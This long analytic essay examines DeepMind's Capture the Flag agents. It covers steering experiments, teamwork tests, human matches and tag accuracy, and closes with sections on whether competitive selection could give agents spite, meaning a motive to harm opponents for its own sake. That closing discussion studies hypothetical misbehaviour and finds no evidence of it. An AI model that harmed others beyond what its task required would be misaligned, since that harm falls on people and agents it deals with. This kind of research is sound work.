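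In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) added a fixed set of numbers to the internal activity of networks trained to play simulated football in teams. One team that rarely passed went from an average of 6 completed passes per match to about 30, and it also passed more against other opponents. Edits meant to make teams win the ball back more often had little effect.

Poupart and colleagues also identify a problem that would affect research on tagging. A common way to find an edit is to compare a network's activity with and without some behaviour, but this can pick up what follows the behaviour and miss what causes it. Around a tag, the comparison might pick up an opponent's disappearance or the arrival of a reward. Their argument applies most clearly to networks without memory. An FTW agent's recurrent state might contain signs of a tag before it happens, but researchers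 would still have to separate these from signs of its aftermath.

Even an edit that changes behaviour may not show how the network normally produces that behaviour. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), a study of language models, the edits that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural change in the model's activity, while edits of natural size did very little. A convincing edit to an FTW agent would need to keep its neurons' activity within the range seen in ordinary games.

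It would also help to edit information about one player at a time. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the behaviour of simple programs that respond to each other. The networks represented each program in a separate part of their internal activity. Replacing the information about one program moved the predictions about 98 per cent of the way to what they should have been. This did not work well for every system they tried, and the networks only made predictions rather than playing a game. If FTW agents also represent players separately, researchers could make one opponent appear dangerous to an agent without changing the agent's information about the other.

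### A test for the FTW agents

The neuron for an opponent holding the flag would be a good first one to edit. When the agent's flag is safe and an opponent without a flag passes some distance from the agent's route, the researchers could hold the neuron at its usual level for when the flag is gone. They would have to repeat the edit at every step, because the screen would still show the flag at base, and they might also have to edit other neurons that carry the same information.

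If the agent now left its route more often to tag the opponent, its tagging would depend at least partly on the state of the flag. If its tagging stayed the same, that would be informative only if the edit had changed other behaviour that depends on the flag, such as going home to look for it. Otherwise, the edit may have failed.

Tagging that didn't depend on the flag could still be useful, for example by protecting the agent from being tagged. The probe suggested above, for whether a tag would help the team win, would allow a more direct test. If the probe worked, researchers could change the agent's internal state from "this tag would help" to "this tag would not help". An objective-directed agent should then stop leaving its position to tag opponents, while an opponent-directed agent should continue.

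To test for spite, researchers would also need to find a representation of the opponent's goals and show that editing it changes the agent's tagging. The preprint reports no such representation. The neuron for an opponent with the flag comes closest, but editing it would also change what the network encodes about the agent's own flag.

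## Tests of teamwork without opponents and with unfamiliar partners

DeepMind did test its agents without opponents, though this is a blunter experiment than editing an agent's network. Jaderberg and colleagues had pairs of agents play fetch, which is Capture the Flag with two teammates and no opposing team. In other tests, the agents played ordinary games with partners they had never trained with, including people.

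### Fetch

Each fetch team was two copies of the same agent, playing on new indoor maps of 17 by 17 cells. Most of the agents had trained on ordinary Capture the Flag and had never played this variant. For comparison, the researchers also trained two agents on fetch, with a reward of 1 for each pick-up and each capture. The results come from 10,000 matches. The last column is the five minutes of a match divided by the number of flags.

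| Team | Flags per match | Seconds per flag |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with default points | 9 | 33 |
| PBT with default points | 14 | 21 |
| Quake III's scripted bots | 14 | 21 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | 23 | 13 |
| FTW | 37 | 8 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy, trained on fetch | 30 | 10 |
| FTW, trained on fetch | 44 | 7 |

The self-play agent did worst, although it had trained with copies of itself as partners, exactly as in fetch.

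The scripted bots scored about 14 at every skill level. Their levels differ mostly in traits such as aim, reaction time and aggression, which don't help in a maze without opponents. This is good evidence that fetch scores don't depend on fighting skill.

The largest increase is from 23 flags to 37. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute it to a "coordination strategy" for moving around the maze that the full FTW agent learned but the ablated agents did not.

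### How much of the score is teamwork

Teamwork can add only so much because there is only one flag to fetch at a time. At best, two agents can take turns, as camping teammates do, with one always waiting where the flag reappears. This doubles a single agent's score, and no division of labour can do better, because an agent has to carry every flag the whole way home.

The FTW pair scored 2.6 times as many flags as the pair trained by PBT with default points, and about four times as many as the self-play pair. Taking turns can't explain all of this difference, unless the weaker pairs scored less than one of their members would have alone. That might have happened if, for example, both agents spent time guarding their base even though there were no opponents to attack it. The FTW agents were probably also better at navigating.

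The increase from 23 to 37 is a factor of 1.6, so a relay could explain all of it. But the full agent probably also has the external memory, which it uses to recall the entrances to the bases, and this should speed up navigation with or without a teammate. The agents trained on fetch show a similar gain, from 30 to 44, so agents don't seem to need opponents in training to benefit from whatever the temporal hierarchy and the memory contribute.

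A single agent's score in the same mazes would have helped a lot. If S₁ is the score of one agent alone and S₂ is the score of two copies, then

r = S₂ / S₁

is about 1 when the second agent adds nothing and 2 when the relay is perfect. If r were close to 2 for the full agent and close to 1 for the ablated one, the researchers' explanation would look right. If r were the same for both, the difference would be in navigation. The preprint gives scores only for pairs. It also includes heat maps of where the FTW agent went in the second half of several matches, but a heat map doesn't show whether one agent was waiting while the other was carrying.

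Fetch also leaves out much of what teammates do for each other in a real game. No opponent threatens the flag carrier, so a teammate has no reason to escort it. The home flag never leaves its base, so agents don't have to defend it, and there are no stand-offs in which each team holds the other's flag. A high score is evidence that two agents can divide a maze between them, and the relay is a fairly simple way to do that.

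With no opponents in the maze, the FTW agents scored 84 per cent as many flags as the agents trained on fetch. Any time they spent looking for opponents or guarding against them probably didn't lower their score much. They clearly go after flags even when there is nobody to beat. We can infer little from this about how they treat opponents who are present, because an agent strongly inclined to tag opponents would have had none to tag.

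The test would be more informative if the researchers added an opponent that can't touch flags or tag anyone, and gave the agents enough games to learn this. If the pair then captured fewer flags than in fetch on the same maps, the difference would measure how much they gave up to chase a harmless opponent. The researchers would also have to keep the opponent from physically blocking the corridors, since that could reduce captures too.

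### Partners from outside the population

DeepMind's evaluation tournaments used ad hoc teams, meaning teams whose members have not trained together or been selected to play together. For each match, DeepMind drew every player at random from a pool that included FTW agents from different stages of training, ablated agents and scripted bots. An FTW agent could therefore be teamed with a near-beginner or a bot, whereas its partners in training came from its own population and were usually about as good as it was.

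The FTW agents earned their high ratings in these mixed matches, so they could win with many kinds of partner. Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind made a stronger claim to The New York Times, that the agents "can adapt to teammates with arbitrary skills". The ratings don't establish this, because a good enough agent would also win with many kinds of partner without changing how it plays.

Changing partners also seems to have been important in training. Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, reports that DeepMind first trained agents in fixed pairs, but switched to random pairing because some agents slacked off. Max Jaderberg told her that one agent in a fixed pair could "become a freeloader" and sit in a corner doing nothing.

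An idle agent can freeload on a capable partner and still do quite well, because it earns reward for its teammate's captures under both the default points and the FTW agents' own tables.

Fixed pairs would also prevent selection from singling out the freeloader. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, so if two agents always play together, their results determine only their combined rating. When partners change, the freeloader's teams lose more often than its partners' other teams do, so its rating drops.

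### Other team sizes

The agents trained only in two-against-two games. Jaderberg and colleagues tested them with one to four players a side, on maps of up to 21 by 21 cells, which is larger than any indoor map in training. They concluded that the agents generalise to different team sizes.

According to Alphr's *Google DeepMind’s AI is becoming adept at team eSports*, the agents had a 74 per cent chance of winning with two players a side and a 65 per cent chance with four. PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* gives 64 per cent for the larger teams. Alphr suggests the drop may mean that some of what the agents learned doesn't scale up.

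Whether that is right depends on who was in the teams. Both outlets say the 74 per cent was for teams made up entirely of agents. If so, the fall is worse than it looks, because under the additive rating formula, doubling the number of better players doubles the rating gap between the teams. A side that wins 74 per cent of games with two players should therefore win about 89 per cent with four.

The preprint's supplement, however, describes tournaments in which each place in a team went to a player drawn at random, so one good player has less influence in a larger team. If the other players' ratings vary with a standard deviation of 300 points, a player who wins 74 per cent of two-a-side games would win between 67 and 68 per cent of four-a-side games, even with no loss of teamwork. This smaller influence would account for most of the reported fall.

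The one-a-side games could be more useful than either figure because they would provide a rating for each agent that doesn't depend on teammates. If pairs of FTW agents won more often than those ratings predict, the excess would directly measure how well they play together. The supplement's text doesn't make this comparison.

### Human teammates

In DeepMind's tournament, 40 people played alongside and against other people, FTW agents, and FTW agents without the temporal hierarchy. The organisers did not tell them which players were agents or allow them to talk to each other.

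No pair of humans beat a pair of FTW agents, but a human partnered with an agent had a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Jaderberg and colleagues take this to suggest that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never seen before.

The rating formula, which assumes no special teamwork of any kind, predicts much the same pattern. A mixed pair facing two agents is weaker only by the gap between one human and one agent. A 5 per cent chance of winning is odds of 1 to 19, which corresponds to a gap of about 510 points. Two humans facing two agents have twice that gap, and their odds are

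1/19 × 1/19 = 1/361

which is a chance of about 0.3 per cent. With so small a chance, human pairs could easily have gone the whole tournament without a win, even if the agents in the mixed pairs took no notice of their human partners.

PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* adds that mixed pairs also captured more flags on average than pairs of humans. This comparison has the same problem, since replacing a weaker player with a stronger one should improve almost any team.

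A test of whether the agents cooperate with people could estimate the skill gap between humans and agents from other games, such as one-a-side matches, and then check whether human-agent pairs win more often than that gap predicts. Another test could pair the same people with a different agent that is as strong as the FTW agent in one-a-side games but has trained only with copies of itself. If people did better with the FTW agent, its training with varied partners would be a likely reason.

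### The survey of players

DeepMind also asked participants about their teammates. In the company's public account, Jaderberg and colleagues write that people rated the agents "more collaborative than human participants".

The account offers only that one sentence, without the questions, rating scale, scores or number of respondents. The preprint and its supplement don't mention a survey, and the press reports don't supply the missing figures. The size of the difference, and whether it could have been due to chance, therefore can't be judged from these accounts.

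The reports also differ on what people said. Lu writes that players preferred agents as teammates, and PBS reports that most of the teammates they preferred were machines. Preferring a teammate is different from finding them collaborative, since people may want a selfish but brilliant player on their side.

The version in PBS is also hard to interpret because participants could be matched with humans and with two kinds of agent. If all three were equally common as partners, two thirds of the teammates would have been machines, and people choosing a favourite at random would have picked a machine most of the time. The actual proportions could have been different, but we can't conclude much from "most" without knowing them.

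The players did not know who was human, so any bias for or against machines should have had little effect on the survey ratings, unless people could guess from the way a teammate moved.

Skill is harder to rule out. Fortune (2018) reported the result in July 2018, ten months before DeepMind published its work on agents with a built-in reaction delay, so the people surveyed had probably played with agents without that delay. A partner who reacts quickly and keeps winning may seem collaborative without doing anything specifically for their teammate. Czarnecki suggested to Lu that people may have liked the agents because they were more goal-directed and cooperative, but being goal-directed might have been enough. A human teammate who wanders off to chase someone could easily seem less collaborative than an agent that keeps going for the flag.

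More recent research suggests that people care about more than results. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) tested five agents that differed in how, and how much, they adapted to their human partner's actions. Participants worked with some of the agents, rated their traits and chose the ones they preferred. Participants favoured agents that were more considerate of their actions over agents that only maximised performance.

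The experiment compared strategies, so it doesn't show whether training in a population produces partners that people like. But its design would have suited the FTW survey. The researchers measured the team's performance, the agent's perceived traits and the person's preference separately, and modelled how the agents' strategies affected these measures. The same three measurements for the FTW agents could show whether people still found them collaborative after allowing for how often the agents won.

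### Riedl's objection and Jaderberg's view

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, did not think the agents were really collaborating. The New York Times reported his view that they merely respond to what is happening in the game, whereas human players exchange messages. MIT Technology Review reported a milder version of his view, that the agents do not collaborate by communicating, as humans do.

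Jaderberg told The New York Times that he did not want to discuss how to define teamwork. But he pointed out that an agent will camp in the opposing base until the flag appears, which he said is "only possible if it is relying on its teammates". The newspaper printed the two views close together but did not indicate that either man was answering the other.

Riedl is right if collaboration requires messages, because the agents cannot send any. The people in DeepMind's tournament weren't allowed to communicate either. Two strangers who silently split up, one to guard the flag and one to attack, would not be collaborating by that standard, though most people would call it teamwork.

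The agents also get information about each other indirectly, without deliberate signals. Each agent sees the status of the flags on its screen, and that status changes when its teammate picks one up. The agent can use this information to decide where to go.

Riedl's other point, that the agents only respond to the game, is more serious. A camping agent may need only the habit "go to the opposing flag, and if it isn't there, wait", which it could follow without keeping track of its teammate. Jaderberg is right that the habit would be pointless without a teammate, since the flag is missing only because a teammate took it. Riedl also told the newspaper that "strategy and coordination in Quake are simple", and the fetch relay fits that description quite well.

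### A testable definition of coordination

Distinguishing reliance from adaptation resolves much of the disagreement. An agent relies on its teammate if its behaviour succeeds only when the teammate does its part. It adapts if it changes its behaviour in response to what the teammate is doing, and the team does better as a result. Camping is good evidence of reliance, but adaptation needs a different kind of test.

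Let m be what the agent can observe about its teammate, x everything else it observes, and a its action. Adaptation then has two conditions. The first is that

P(a | x, m) ≠ P(a | x, m′)

for at least some situations, where m′ is a different state of the teammate. The agent acts differently when only the teammate has changed. The second is that

W(m) > W(m′)

where W(m) is how often the team wins when the agent receives true information about its teammate and W(m′) is how often it wins when the researchers substitute false information. The second condition is there because an agent might react to its teammate in ways that don't help, such as trailing after them for no reason.

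Neither condition requires messages, so agents and silent humans can meet both. The reported results don't show that the agents meet either one. The neuron that encodes whether a teammate has the flag could let an agent adapt, but the preprint doesn't report how the agent behaves when that information is wrong.

Researchers could test both conditions by editing the image the agent sees to move or remove its teammate, as long as the edit also covered the flag status on the screen. They would need a control, such as an equally large change to the scenery, because any strange image might make the agent play worse.

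An easier test to run would use a scripted teammate that stays at home to defend in half the games, chosen at random, and always attacks in the other half. An agent that adapts should defend less when its teammate is already defending. The teammate's role also affects how often the opponents get hold of the flag, so the agent's behaviour should be compared between moments when the flags are in the same state. If the agent defended just as much in both halves, its teamwork would consist of habits that happen to fit a partner's. Those habits could still be very effective, particularly with partners that had learned the same ones, but less so with an unfamiliar partner that stayed at home to defend.

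## Tests of strength and of how much tagging mattered

DeepMind's tournament with human players, which also produced the results on mixed teams, was mainly a test of the agents' strength. Jaderberg and colleagues split the 40 participants, who had all played first-person games before, into five tournaments of eight. The participants received instructions and played two games against Bot 3, then seven games in random teams. The maps were indoor mazes of 17 by 17 cells that neither the humans nor the agents had seen.

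When two humans faced two FTW agents, the humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per five-minute game. This is a large gap, since a pair of FTW agents averages only 37 flags on maps of this size when nobody is trying to stop it.

The agents, though, had trained for roughly 450,000 games, while the participants had played two before the mixed matches. The tournament is good evidence that the agents could beat experienced players who were new to this version of the game, but weaker evidence about how well people could do with time to prepare.

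Seven games are too few to rate one person reliably, so the researchers pooled the participants. They treated the top 20 per cent, or eight people, as "strong" and the other 32 as "average". If they used the same games to pick the strong group and to rate it, the group would include some people who had just been lucky, and its rating would be a little too high. The agents' true lead over strong players would then be larger than reported.

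The agents' lead over humans looks smaller in press reports. Slashdot quotes figures from The Verge that give the agents a 74 per cent chance of winning, strong humans 52 per cent and average humans 43 per cent. These are probably averages over games in random teams, not an agent's chance of beating a human.

### Ratings of the ablated agents

The rating chart in Jaderberg and colleagues' public account starts at an Elo rating of about 500, the level of an agent that acts at random. By the end of training, the FTW agents reach nearly 1,600. The preprint usually sets Bot 4, the second-highest level of scripted player, at 1,000. If the chart uses the same scale, two FTW agents would lose to two copies of Bot 4 about once in a thousand games.

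The self-play agent rewarded only for the match result stays close to 500 throughout. The self-play agent with default points becomes a competent player but levels off below the strong humans. The two agents differ only in their reward, so the improvement from learning nothing to playing fairly well came from rewarding individual events, including tags.

Comparing PBT with default points against FTW without temporal hierarchy isolates the effect of the evolved reward. DeepMind trained both versions on indoor maps and again on outdoor maps. According to the preprint, the full combination of components performed best.

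In fetch, which has no opponents, the agent with the evolved reward scored 23 flags and the agent with default points scored 14. The gain must have come from something other than fighting, such as going more directly for the flag. But tagging may still have mattered indirectly, because the agent with default points may have learned to spend time looking for opponents to tag and kept looking when there were none.

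The ablations therefore suggest that the evolved reward as a whole helped the agents play better, but they do not isolate the effect of rewarding tags.

### Accuracy, speed and range

DeepMind's researchers also considered a simpler explanation for the agents' strength, that the agents were better shots. They compared the tagging of humans and FTW agents and found large differences, some favoring the agents and others the humans.

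| Measure | FTW agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tag attempts that succeeded | 80% | 48% |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Successful tags from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

The accuracy figure counts only "valid" attempts, a term the preprint doesn't define. These presumably exclude shots fired when no opponent was in range. If so, an agent that fired constantly could still score 80 per cent, so the figure is weak evidence of how readily the agents tried to tag.

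The times are substitutes for reaction time, which the researchers couldn't measure directly in a full game. Timing starts when an opponent enters the player's 90-degree field of view and stops when the player fires with the opponent inside a 10-degree cone around the centre of the screen. Only opponents within 1.5 map units count. For both humans and agents, opponents entered the cone in less than 200 ms on average, perhaps sometimes only because the player was already facing the right way. Most of the difference between humans and agents therefore arose after the opponent entered the cone.

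The agents' successful tags came sooner on average than their attempts, probably because the two averages cover different encounters. Quick attempts may have been more likely to hit. Humans took longer to make a successful tag than to attempt one, as one would expect if they often missed and had to fire again.

Stronger agents generally responded faster than weaker ones. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in response speed between strong and average human players. Speed may matter less for human players than knowing where to go, although a comparison with only eight strong players could easily miss a modest difference.

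Humans had the advantage at long range because they saw a sharper image and could aim more finely, whereas an agent could turn only by a small or a large fixed amount. The preprint suggests that this is why the agents almost never tagged anyone from far away. The agents may have been unable to see or hit distant opponents, so the fact that they left them alone is poor evidence that they chose targets by importance.

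### Reducing the agents' accuracy and speed

To find out how much tagging accuracy contributed to winning, the researchers cancelled a random share of the agents' tags in games against Bot 3. Cancelling half of them lowered the agents' accuracy from 80 to 40 per cent, slightly below the human figure, and their win rate from 100 to 90 per cent.

When their tagging accuracy was about human level, the agents still beat Bot 3 more often than the human players did. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that accuracy was only one factor in the agents' performance, which seems right. According to the supplement, however, the agents' average difference in flag captures at that accuracy was comparable to the humans', so a good part of their usual winning margin may have come from accurate tagging.

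A drop of ten percentage points also understates the effect, because the win rate started at its ceiling. In the Elo formula, a fixed loss of skill divides a team's odds of winning by a fixed amount. A 90 per cent win rate means odds of 9 to 1. If the original figure was at least 99.5 per cent before rounding, the odds had been at least 199 to 1. They therefore fell by a factor of at least

199 / 9 ≈ 22

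Against an equally strong team, the odds of winning start at 1 to 1, and dividing them by 22 would leave a win rate of about 4 per cent. This calculation is rough, since Elo is least reliable for very one-sided matches and the 100 per cent may itself be approximate. But it suggests that losing half their tags could have lowered the agents' win rate far more against an equal opponent than it did against Bot 3.

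In another experiment, the researchers cancelled tag actions to delay successful tags. Raising the average time for a successful tag from 233 ms to 375 ms did not affect the win rate against Bot 3, but at 448 ms the win rate fell to 85 per cent.

This was only a rough test of slower reactions, because the agents still saw opponents and turned towards them as early as before. Only their firing was delayed. Even 448 ms is well below the human average of 627 ms. Cancelling more than 90 per cent of the actions did not change the times further, which the researchers acknowledge as a limit of the method.

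DeepMind didn't retrain the agents for either experiment. An agent that had always played with a faulty gadget might have learned to rely on it less, perhaps by avoiding fights or staying closer to its teammate. The preprint therefore treats these win rates as a lower bound on what agents with such limitations could achieve.

### Two professional testers

People who had time to study the agents did much better than the tournament players. DeepMind asked two professional games testers to play as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. The testers could talk to each other.

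After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had played exploratory games to learn and map the agents' preferred routes, then coordinated their flag runs to avoid those routes. The agents could fire at a visible opponent within about a quarter of a second, but this speed helped little when they didn't encounter the testers.

DeepMind then gave the testers a new map for every game, as in the agents' training. The testers found no strategy that won consistently, winning 25 per cent of games and drawing 6.3 per cent. They probably spent about six hours on each part, since the preprint's main text mentions 12 hours of practice and IEEE Spectrum reports a total of 12 hours.

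The preprint doesn't give the number of games. The percentages would fit four wins and one draw in 16 games, or a multiple of these numbers. If there were only 16 games, the testers' long-run win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent.

The two results are consistent if the testers' main advantage was knowing the map. The agents had stopped learning by then, so they kept using the same routes however often they lost. The testers could adapt between games, but what they learned about routes was useless once the map changed.

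Like the Capture the Flag agents, strong Go programs beat almost everyone but have habits that a careful opponent can exploit. FAR AI's *Human games* describes how Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, learned a strategy by studying the games of a program that could beat such systems. He then used it to defeat several of them without a computer's help during play, including a version of KataGo that would normally be far stronger than any human. Unlike the testers' strategy, which depended on one map, Pelrine's worked against different systems.

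The testers' success is also slight evidence that the agents didn't seek out opponents, since agents that did should be harder to avoid by taking another route. But the agents may have looked for opponents and just been bad at finding players they couldn't see, and the preprint doesn't report how they behaved when the testers stayed out of sight.

### Agents trained with a delay

DeepMind later trained agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 ms, or four of the agent's decision steps. If they otherwise responded as quickly as the original agents, they would have needed about 525 ms to attempt a tag, close to the human average of 559 ms. Because the delay was present throughout training, they could learn to allow for it, for example by aiming ahead of a moving opponent.

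The public account gives the following win rates for humans against these agents:

| Human players | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Professional testers | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Intermediate players | 12% |

These agents trained and played with a reaction delay similar to a person's, and they still won most of their games against people. This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments provided that the agents didn't depend on superhuman reactions.

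The testers' 30 per cent is only slightly higher than the 25 per cent they managed against the original agents on changing maps. If the conditions were similar, the delay made little difference to their results. The strong players' 21 per cent is harder to compare with the first tournament because the chart lists delayed agents as both teammates and opponents. Some of the humans' wins may therefore have come with an agent as a teammate.

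PBS describes the delay as part of the 40-person tournament, but the 2018 preprint mentions no delay in its account of that tournament, and DeepMind presents the tests of delayed agents as a further study. Agents without the delay therefore achieved the margin of 16 flags.

DeepMind also found that the delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude from the similar tag counts that these agents had no advantage in tagging. This goes a bit too far, since a tag that stops a flag carrier at the last moment counts the same as a tag on a player who was doing nothing important. A player who spends more time carrying flags may also have fewer chances to tag.

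An agent that neglected flags to go after opponents should have had more tags and fewer flag events than a human. The delayed agents showed no sign of this. But the human tag count doesn't measure how many tags a team needs to win, because people may also tag opponents for fun.

### Tags that brought no benefit

For a single tag, the relevant quantity is

Δ = P(win | the agent tags) − P(win | the agent carries on with what it was doing)

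A tag with Δ at or below zero either made no difference to the team or hurt it. DeepMind's researchers didn't estimate Δ for individual tags or count how many of them didn't help. The accuracy experiment roughly measures how much successful tags contributed on average, and that average can be high even if most of them were useless.

Suppose two agents each make 20 tags a game. Each of the first agent's tags raises its team's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. Two of the second agent's tags raise its team's chance by 10 points each, and the other 18 have no effect. Cancelling half the tags at random would lower each team's chance of winning by 10 points on average, so the experiment would give the same result for an agent whose tags were all useful and for one whose tags had no effect nine times out of ten.

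The experiment also doesn't measure what the agent loses by attempting a tag. When the researchers cancelled a tag, the agent had already turned to aim or left its route, so they were comparing hitting with missing. To learn whether the agent should have gone after the opponent at all, they would have to compare both outcomes with staying on course.

The agents still won 90 per cent of their games against Bot 3 with half their tags cancelled, so in most games they made more tags than they needed to win. They also captured more flags than they needed, since a team that wins by 16 would still have won with 15 fewer. An agent that doesn't know how close a game will be has good reason to make extra tags and captures.

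The researchers could have adapted their method to look for wasted tags. In games between equally strong teams, they could have canceled only tags on players without a flag and checked whether the win rate changed. If it didn't, those tags were useless as a group. In other games, they could have stopped the agents from leaving their routes to make such tags. Any rise in the win rate would show how much the pursuit had lowered it.

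## Why wanting to win and wanting opponents harmed look alike

Capture the Flag has two teams, and whatever improves one team's chance of winning reduces the other's. An agent that wants to win will therefore play the same way as one that wants its opponents to lose. Only harm that doesn't help an agent's team win can reveal a hostile motive, which is why wasted tags matter.

### Two goals with the same ranking

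Let W(π) be the chance that an agent's team wins when the agent follows policy π. Jaderberg and colleagues break ties at random in their definition of winning, so exactly one team wins each game and the opponents' chance is 1 − W(π). Raising W(π) lowers 1 − W(π) by the same amount, so an agent that wants to win and an agent that wants its opponents to lose rank all policies in the same order, whatever the map and whoever else is playing.

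Mixing the two goals changes nothing. If an agent gives weight a to winning and weight b to the opponents not winning, it maximises

a·W − b·(1 − W) = (a + b)·W − b

This rises with W as long as a + b is positive, so the ranking of policies stays the same whether the agent mostly wants to win or mostly wants its opponents harmed. The weight b can also be negative. An agent that values an opposing win half as much as its own has b = −a/2 and maximises (a/2)·W + a/2, so it still plays just as hard against its opponents.

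Without the rule that a coin toss settles ties, wanting to win and wanting to stop the opponents from winning could lead to different choices. Suppose a bold policy wins 50 per cent of games, draws 10 and loses 40, while a cautious one wins 45, draws 30 and loses 25. An agent that counts only its own wins prefers the bold policy, and an agent that only wants to stop the opponents from winning prefers the cautious one. Once a coin toss settles the draws, the bold policy wins 55 per cent and the cautious one 60, so both agents choose the cautious policy. The preprint's ratings have the same effect because they count a draw as half a win, as does the self-play agent's reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

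Adding a third team would also make the two motives lead to different behavior. Suppose teams A, B and C have chances of winning of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. An agent on team A can go for a flag, which raises its own team's chance to 0.45, or harass team B, which changes the three chances to 0.42, 0.10 and 0.48. An agent that wants to win goes for the flag, while one that wants team B to lose harasses team B, even though most of the benefit goes to team C. The FTW agents never faced a choice like this.

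### A liking for tags

Losing is only one kind of harm. An agent might also like tagging opponents for its own sake. Suppose it values each tag as much as an increase of L in its chance of winning. It then looks for the policy with the highest

W(π) + L·N(π)

where N is the expected number of tags. L summarises the agent's choices and need not correspond to any number inside its network. It is also separate from the internal reward for tags, which shaped the network during training but may not have left a matching preference behind.

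Suppose an agent is heading for the opposing flag and its team has a 0.80 chance of winning. Turning off its route to tag an opponent who has no flag would lower that chance to 0.78. The agent makes the detour if 0.78 + L is more than 0.80, so L, its liking for tags, must be above 0.02. An agent with a liking of 0 or 0.01 stays on its route.

| Chance of winning if the agent tags (0.80 if it doesn't) | Agents that make the tag |
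|---|---|
| 0.83 | All those with L above −0.03 |
| 0.80 | All those with L above 0 |
| 0.78 | All those with L above 0.02 |
| 0.70 | All those with L above 0.10 |

When a tag helps an agent win, even an agent that slightly dislikes tagging will make it. These tags are therefore almost no evidence about L, the agent's liking for tagging, however many researchers record. When a tag doesn't affect the outcome, an agent with any liking for tagging will make it, but an agent with L = 0 has no reason to hold back and may tag out of habit. Researchers can distinguish an agent that likes tagging from an indifferent one only by tags that lower its chance of winning.

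A single choice gives only a bound on L, so researchers would need to offer many detours that lower the win rate by different amounts and find the reduction at which the agent stops taking them. They would also need to measure each reduction fairly precisely. Distinguishing a win rate of 0.80 from one of 0.78 takes about 6,500 games with the detour and 6,500 without it, for 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is a lot of games for people but not for agents, since DeepMind ran 10,000 matches for its fetch results.

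Mistaken estimates are a bigger problem. An agent that doesn't enjoy tagging opponents will still make the detour if it wrongly expects the tag to raise its team's chance of winning to 0.81. If it consistently overestimates how much tags help its team win, its choices look just like those of an agent that enjoys tagging.

Selection for winning would do little to remove a slight liking for harming opponents. Suppose a pair of agents with this liking wins 48 per cent of its games against an otherwise identical pair without it. That is a difference of about 7 Elo points per player. On the more sensible reading of the copying rule, population-based training replaces an agent when the gap reaches about 74 points. A liking with so small an effect would almost never trigger a replacement by itself, though it would count against an agent that was already behind. An agent that hurt its chances of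 winning by making detours throughout the game would be much more likely to be replaced.

### How training could produce spite

Training can tolerate a motive without favouring it. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes several ways in which training could favour spite, which by the Center's definition requires that an agent wants to frustrate others as an end in itself.

Harming others can be a direct proxy for success. If training keeps whichever agent has the highest score, an agent can get ahead by raising its own score or by lowering everyone else's. A motive to harm the others then leads to behaviour that training selects, even if the others never change how they play in response.

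Selection in the FTW population was relative. A team won by capturing more flags than its opponents, however few that was, and an agent avoided being replaced by a copy if its rating was not too far below that of the agent it was compared with. Each time an agent beat its opponents, their ratings fell, and it could be compared with any of them next.

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examines the same incentive in human-designed programs in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. He imagines a tournament in which players can sometimes secretly remove 100 points from an opponent's score without losing any of their own. If prizes depend on a player's own points, the player has no reason to do this. If prizes depend on rank, the player should always do it, and should even give up a few of their own points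 for the chance, because the opponent may drop below them.

Oesterheld notes that the incentive to harm opponents depends on the number of players. With only two, the contest is completely zero-sum. In a large pool, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival, so harming it brings little benefit. He proposes splitting the pool into two groups, where each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so that no program competes for rank with its opponents. However, each program then meets only about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less reliable.

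This remedy would only partly work for the FTW agents. If PBT compared agents only with others they never faced, lowering a particular opponent's rating would no longer help an agent survive. But the agent's team could still win only if the opposing team lost. In Oesterheld's tournament, points have meaning apart from rank, whereas the result of a Capture the Flag game is itself a comparison between two teams.

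Some researchers think that human hostility towards outsiders evolved through zero-sum competition between groups. The Center also suggests that something similar could happen in machine learning when agents belong to groups and either compete for scarce resources or are selected for how well their group does relative to others. Capture the Flag fits that description closely, because two teams fight over two flags and selection depends on which team wins. Scientists have also suggested that kinship played a part in humans, since harming distant relatives can benefit close ones. PBT creates close relatives by copying agents, but it doesn't put them on the same team.

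Spite can also result from a useful tendency that carries over to situations where it has no use. The Center mentions evidence that people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, when revenge can't deter anything. It also points out that training can't correct a harsh response to a situation that never comes up during training. An FTW agent might similarly have learned to tag opponents as a general rule. Its training games contained no harmless opponents, so it would not have learned to make an exception for them.

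Two other mechanisms on the Center's list are a poor fit. An agent could pick up spite by imitating people, but the FTW agents learned without human demonstrations. Spite could also work as a commitment, because others may give way to an agent if they know it will accept large losses to hurt anyone who crosses it. But in some of the theoretical models the Center cites, selection doesn't favour such motives when other agents can't observe them. FTW agents faced a changing set of opponents, saw them only as figures on a coarse image and had no way to make threats. And when one team's gain is always the other's loss, neither side can offer a concession that would leave both better off.

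*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also lists "undesirable dispositions from competition" among the risks of selection. Its taxonomy and the Center's mechanisms give reasons to look for spite in competitively trained agents, but no evidence that the FTW agents had it.

### Reasons to doubt it in the FTW agents

The random teams make a lasting grudge unlikely, but they do little to prevent hostility towards current opponents. The agents already had to tell teammates from opponents in every game, so such hostility would have required no extra skill, and changing teams would not have penalised it.

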